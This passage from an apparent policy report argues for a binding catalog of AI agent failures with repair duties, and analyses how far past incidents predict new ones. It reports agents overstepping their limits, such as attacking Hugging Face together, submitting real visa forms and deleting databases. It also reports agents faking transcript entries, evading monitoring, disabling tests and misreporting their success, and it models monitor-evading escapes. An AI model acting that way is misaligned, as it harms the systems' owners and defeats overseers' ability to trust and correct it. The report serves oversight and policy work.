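Federal agencies can't dispute an entry in CISA's catalog, but a private company facing an expensive repair would expect to. It might deny that its model caused the failure, or argue that a cheaper measure would work as well. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the developer notice and a chance to solve the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

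These protections are reasonable for an order that could stop a company's main product, but they would be too slow and costly for hundreds of minor entries. Separate deadlines for containment and repair would help, because the containment measure could stay in force during an appeal while the developer waited for the result before paying for retraining. A small expert panel could hear disputes about the evidence within days, leaving only the largest cases to the courts.

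Developers should also be able to get an entry corrected when new evidence appears. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was incomplete, and an order based on it might have required the wrong repair.

### A duty to answer each entry

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce serious risks. Under California's SB 53, large developers can be fined for breaking promises in their frameworks.

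A catalog could build on this by requiring developers to respond to each entry by a deadline. A developer would have to state that its models don't have the failure, that it has fixed them, or that it has decided not to fix them and why. The developer would choose what to do about the failure, and a regulator would step in only if the response was late, false or plainly inadequate. None of the three state laws is known to contain such a requirement.

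Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies the main weakness of this route, which is that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their promises. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its point is hard to dispute. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and leaves government bodies to verify them, and they conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

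The July text of the FRONTIER Act would add a yearly independent audit of whether the developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But it would let a developer make a major change to the framework and publish the reason up to 30 days later, so the developer could delete a duty to answer entries if that duty existed only in the framework. The duty would have to be in the law itself or in the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set.

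Frameworks under these laws also cover catastrophic risks, so a developer could argue that an agent's unauthorised cancellations fall outside its framework. A legislature would need to extend the duty to any failure in the catalog.

For ordinary failures, a duty to answer is probably the best place to start. It applies to companies that don't sell to the government, takes little work when a model doesn't have the problem, and creates a public record of who refused to make a repair. Regulators could save their orders for dangerous failures and for developers that don't answer. Purchasing rules would still be useful for open-weight models, where the people running the copies have to act.

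### A sample entry

The illustrative entry below is based on the visa forms that one of Anthropic's models submitted in 2026. No authority has issued it, and its identifier, deadlines and test are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIF-2026-0001 |
| Failure | When a practice copy of a web form doesn't load, the agent finds the real form and submits it |
| Known events | 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August 2026 |
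| Model | Claude; Anthropic to supply the exact version |
| Setting | A task run by Anthropic, with live web access |
| Evidence level | 3, attributed |
| Known harm | Minor; the department processed none of the applications |
| Likelihood of recurrence | Unknown; Anthropic to supply the number of runs |
| Who must act | Anthropic must repair; other frontier developers must test their models |
| Containment | Within 14 days, block live web access in tasks that use practice copies |
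| Repair | Within 60 days |
| Test of repair | 3,000 runs without a real submission, at least half on unseen forms; the agent must still complete practice forms that work |
| Appeal | Within 10 days, to an expert panel; containment stays in force |
| Status | Contained in Anthropic's internal evaluations; open for other uses |

The evidence reaches the third level of the scale for confirming failures because Anthropic's transcripts show what its model did and the State Department has commented publicly on the case.

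If the repaired model completes 3,000 runs without submitting a real form, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. This fairly lenient standard suits a failure that wasted a little of a government department's time. If the same behaviour could send a wrong prescription to a pharmacy, the entry should require a much longer test and a shorter deadline.

The tester can't use the State Department's website, because each failed run would submit another false application. The test needs a broken practice copy and a convincing imitation of the real site. The tester would use the imitation site's records to count submissions. A model that recognised the imitation might behave better than usual, so the catalog's keeper should still look for new cases in real use.

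The entry has two statuses because Anthropic's decision to cut web access protects outsiders only from its own evaluations. A customer could still give the same model a browser and a practice form that doesn't load. The model may not fail there, but the entry should stay open until a test shows that it doesn't.

Governments have almost no existing power to enforce this entry. The failure is far too mild for an EU order, and it doesn't involve the catastrophic risks that California's frameworks cover. CISA could perhaps restrict agencies' own use of the model, but the forms came from Anthropic's use. The White House has demanded that AI companies remedy security incidents, but it hasn't said how it would enforce this. Of the three federal bills, only the SAFE AI Act's standards and the MONITOR Act's approvals look broad enough to cover the failure, and the regulator would have to choose to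 use them for something so minor.

The other developers would have the same 60 days to test their own agents. For a developer whose model passed, the work would amount to a few thousand short runs. If the model failed, the developer could fix it before the agent submitted anything to a real government website.

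## Can a record of past failures protect against new ones?

A binding list can make developers fix failures that have already happened. It offers much less protection against failures nobody has seen, and with frontier AI the first case of a new failure could be the most harmful.

### The argument against waiting for harm

People usually learn to handle a danger by trial and error. When something goes wrong, they limit the damage and take more care next time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this can't work for a disaster that wipes out humanity, because nobody would survive to take more care. A weaker form of the argument applies to harms that people would survive but couldn't reverse, such as the release of an engineered virus.

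Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was one of the three outside researchers who investigated the breach, and she considers it far more severe than any previous public case of agents misbehaving. She expects extremely rapid advances over the following six months and isn't sure that another warning will come in time. To her, the breach feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so this is a personal impression, but her worry doesn't depend on it. If agents become more dangerous faster than anyone can confirm failures and order repairs, a catalog will always describe weaker systems than the ones in use.

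A record can go out of date within months. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the breach, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. But none of these agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44. In July, OpenAI's agents put false entries into their own transcripts. METR had warned that companies might have missed or withheld much worse cases, but a reader who used the catalog to judge what agents could do would have trusted the transcripts too much.

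Fixing the specific weakness that agents exploited may not help for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What a clean record can show

When a catalog contains no case of some failure, the failure may be impossible, or it may just not have happened yet. Statistics can put a limit on how likely it is. Suppose that people have used an agent n times without the failure, and that each use carries the same independent chance p of causing it. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible p is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

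(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends this "rule of three" to anyone who might call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Uses without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures that this rate would cause in a billion uses |
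|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A million uses without a failure is compatible with 3,000 failures in the next billion. That might be acceptable if the failure is a lost draft of an email, but a developer would need far more evidence if it is an attack on a hospital. The last row shows why that evidence can't come from experience alone. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require three billion uses without a failure, and people would be taking the risk each time.

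The limit is a worst case, not a forecast, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up several worst cases exaggerates the danger. If ten kinds of failure have each happened zero times in the same million uses, adding their limits gives 30 in a million. But since none of the ten happened in those million uses, the rule gives a combined limit of only 3 in a million.

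People can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should use everything they know, especially when they have observed no failures. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to fail once in 10 million uses, and that otherwise it never fails this way. A million clean uses would lower that chance only to about 9%, because a model with this tendency would probably have produced a clean record anyway. If the model does have it, a billion uses would produce about 100 failures.

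The rule also assumes that every use carries the same risk. A new model can have a different failure rate, so its count starts at zero. The count loses most of its value when the same model is used for a new task. An agent that has drafted a million emails without incident has shown very little about what it would do with access to a company's bank account. Engineers may have good reasons to expect similar behaviour, but those reasons come from their knowledge of the model, not from the count.

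The uses also aren't always independent. In the July tests, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart shared their discoveries and attacked Hugging Face together. A thousand runs without a failure would have given little warning of that, since one agent's success changed what the others did. Finally, the formula assumes that every failure is recorded. If only one failure in 100 reaches the catalog, a million uses with no recorded failure are consistent with a true rate as high as 300 in a million.

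### Do AI failures repeat?

A record is useful if the same failures keep happening. When McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, he argued that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no collective memory.

The clearest example of a failure recurring at another company is the deletion of customers' databases, first by Replit's coding agent and nine months later, at PocketOS, by an agent in a different company's tool. Break-ins recurred too, with Anthropic disclosing its own after OpenAI's became public. METR's 44 cases also come from several developers, but they can't be used to tell which developer has the most failures. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, perhaps because Anthropic publishes more.

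*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives better evidence, because its researchers knew how many sessions they had examined. Of 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2% (roughly 170) included severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. The two groups may overlap. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. At that rate, a team that ran 50 sessions a week would have about one severe case of each behaviour per week, though other teams' work may differ.

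Repetition within a broad category is weaker evidence. Many of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July resembled those in earlier roundups, including scams, synthetic sexual images and errors in legal records (AI Incident Database, 2026). The database's editor warns that these groupings don't measure frequency. Two scams may also share no flaw that a developer could fix. McGregor himself notes that the causes of incidents vary: one system mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, while a companion chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide.

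A catalog might not prevent a failure from recurring, even after recording it. At least three catalogs recorded the Replit deletion, and the PocketOS deletion happened anyway. This may be because publicity isn't enough without a duty to act, but the problem may also have been too difficult to fix, or the maker of the tool PocketOS used may have tried a fix that failed.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

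Supporters of near-miss reporting hope that minor events will reveal a danger before it kills anyone. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave this idea its most famous numbers in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every workplace accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

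Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's main critics, points out that nobody can check the ratio because the original records are no longer available. He also disputes the conclusion, because severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Preventing falls on the stairs, for example, doesn't make a chemical tank less likely to explode. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks.

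The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A developer could halve its chatbot's factual errors and learn nothing about whether its agents will break into another company's systems. If both kinds of failure were counted together, the total could fall while the more dangerous kind became more common.

A single near miss can predict a disaster that could happen the same way. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it didn't. Eighteen months later, another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island, partly melted after the same type of valve stuck open and operators made the same mistake.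 One incident had been enough to reveal the danger, but someone needed to be responsible for acting on it. OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face breach, but the people handling them didn't connect them.

Engineers can use near misses to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues describe event trees, which nuclear engineers use to map what could follow from an initial fault. In an invented example, an agent tries to leave its test environment in one of every 1,000 runs. The environment fails to hold it one time in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. The chance of an unnoticed escape is therefore:

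1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1 million runs

A record of failed attempts would help to estimate the first number long before any agent escaped. But the monitor's one-in-ten miss rate has to hold for agents that have escaped. If an escaped agent can tamper with the monitor, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with their records, the monitor might miss nine escapes in ten, making unnoticed escapes nine times as common. Ziosi and colleagues consider such links between risks a central difficulty in modelling frontier AI, and note that there may be little or no past data on rare, severe risks.

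Mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but AI developers also lack a widely adopted system for doing so, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The records need to explain causes, because a bare count would repeat the problem with Heinrich's ratio. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned repair would fix the cause. Such an investigation could take months, so it suits a few serious cases rather than every failed attempt.

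### Did anyone predict the Hugging Face breach?

People don't have to wait for a record of new failures if they can predict them by reasoning about how AI systems work. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) argues that the breach was "exactly what has been predicted", and that it matched predictions in more respects than its writer had expected. Researchers had warned for years that capable agents might deceive people and cheat to reach a goal.

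But they hadn't predicted the details. Cotra, who works on this kind of risk, assumed before the investigation that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. She hadn't expected hundreds of agents to work together, or some to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. A developer needs such details to choose a repair, and these came from the transcripts. One successful prediction is also little evidence of how reliable such predictions are, unless someone counts the ones that failed.

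A record of observed failures can show that people have overestimated a risk as well as that they have underestimated one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that models that scheme in tests may not do so in real use. If a predicted failure stays rare despite heavy use and good monitoring, developers can spend their time on something else.

### What a record adds to other safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can do | Where it fails alone | What a record adds |
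|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Measures failures under controlled conditions | Misses conditions that testers didn't reproduce | Real cases to turn into tests |
| Safety case | Makes the developer explain why a system is safe | Depends on assumptions that may be false | Events that contradict an assumption |
| Resilience | Limits the damage from failures nobody predicted | Can't reverse every harm | Evidence of which defences failed |

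An evaluation can give a false result even when the testers have thought of the right failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already recognised.

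Tests of frontier models have other gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its users will, and that most tests examine one model by itself. A catalog can help fill these gaps, but a test that only repeats a recorded event is too narrow. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and how it recovers from errors. Testers could start from the Replit deletion and vary these conditions to find related failures that haven't happened yet.

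A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that its agents were safe because staff would notice any misbehaviour in the transcripts, and METR's 44 cases would have supported that claim. The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts undermine the argument for every developer that relies on it, even if its own agents have never falsified anything. A catalog entry could therefore require developers to revise their safety cases as well as test their models.

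### Approval in advance or resilience

The argument for requiring government approval of advanced models before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, is strong when harm is irreversible. A regulator with this power can act before anyone is harmed. The company that expects to profit from a model has to show that the model is safe, as drug companies do for new drugs, instead of leaving the public to discover that it isn't. Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. The rule of three also supports advance approval, since a clean record for the last model can't establish that the next one is safe.

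But a regulator that approves models before release has to rely on evaluations and safety cases, which have the weaknesses described above. The FDA approves drugs in advance and still needs reports of the rare reactions that trials miss. Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model did most of the hacking during a test. To prevent a breach like that, a regulator would need a say in how companies test and use models internally.

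Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, the most neglected of them. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

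The breach gives some support to their emphasis on resilience. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and replaced stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the attack took only a few days and didn't depend on any organisation adopting new technology. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to AI in medicine or law, but much less protection against agents that attack systems already connected to the internet.

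The disagreement is therefore partly about which harms to plan for. If an agent deletes a database that has a good backup, the owner can restore it and other developers can learn from the mistake. Requiring approval of every model to prevent such losses could cost more than the losses. But waiting for a confirmed case before acting would be indefensible if a model could help someone cause mass deaths.

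A binding list can allow for this difference. CISA already does something similar by giving its shortest deadline to some dangerous flaws that nobody has exploited. A regulator for frontier AI could require containment when a test reveals a failure that could cause severe, irreversible harm, and wait for a real-world case only when the damage would be reversible.
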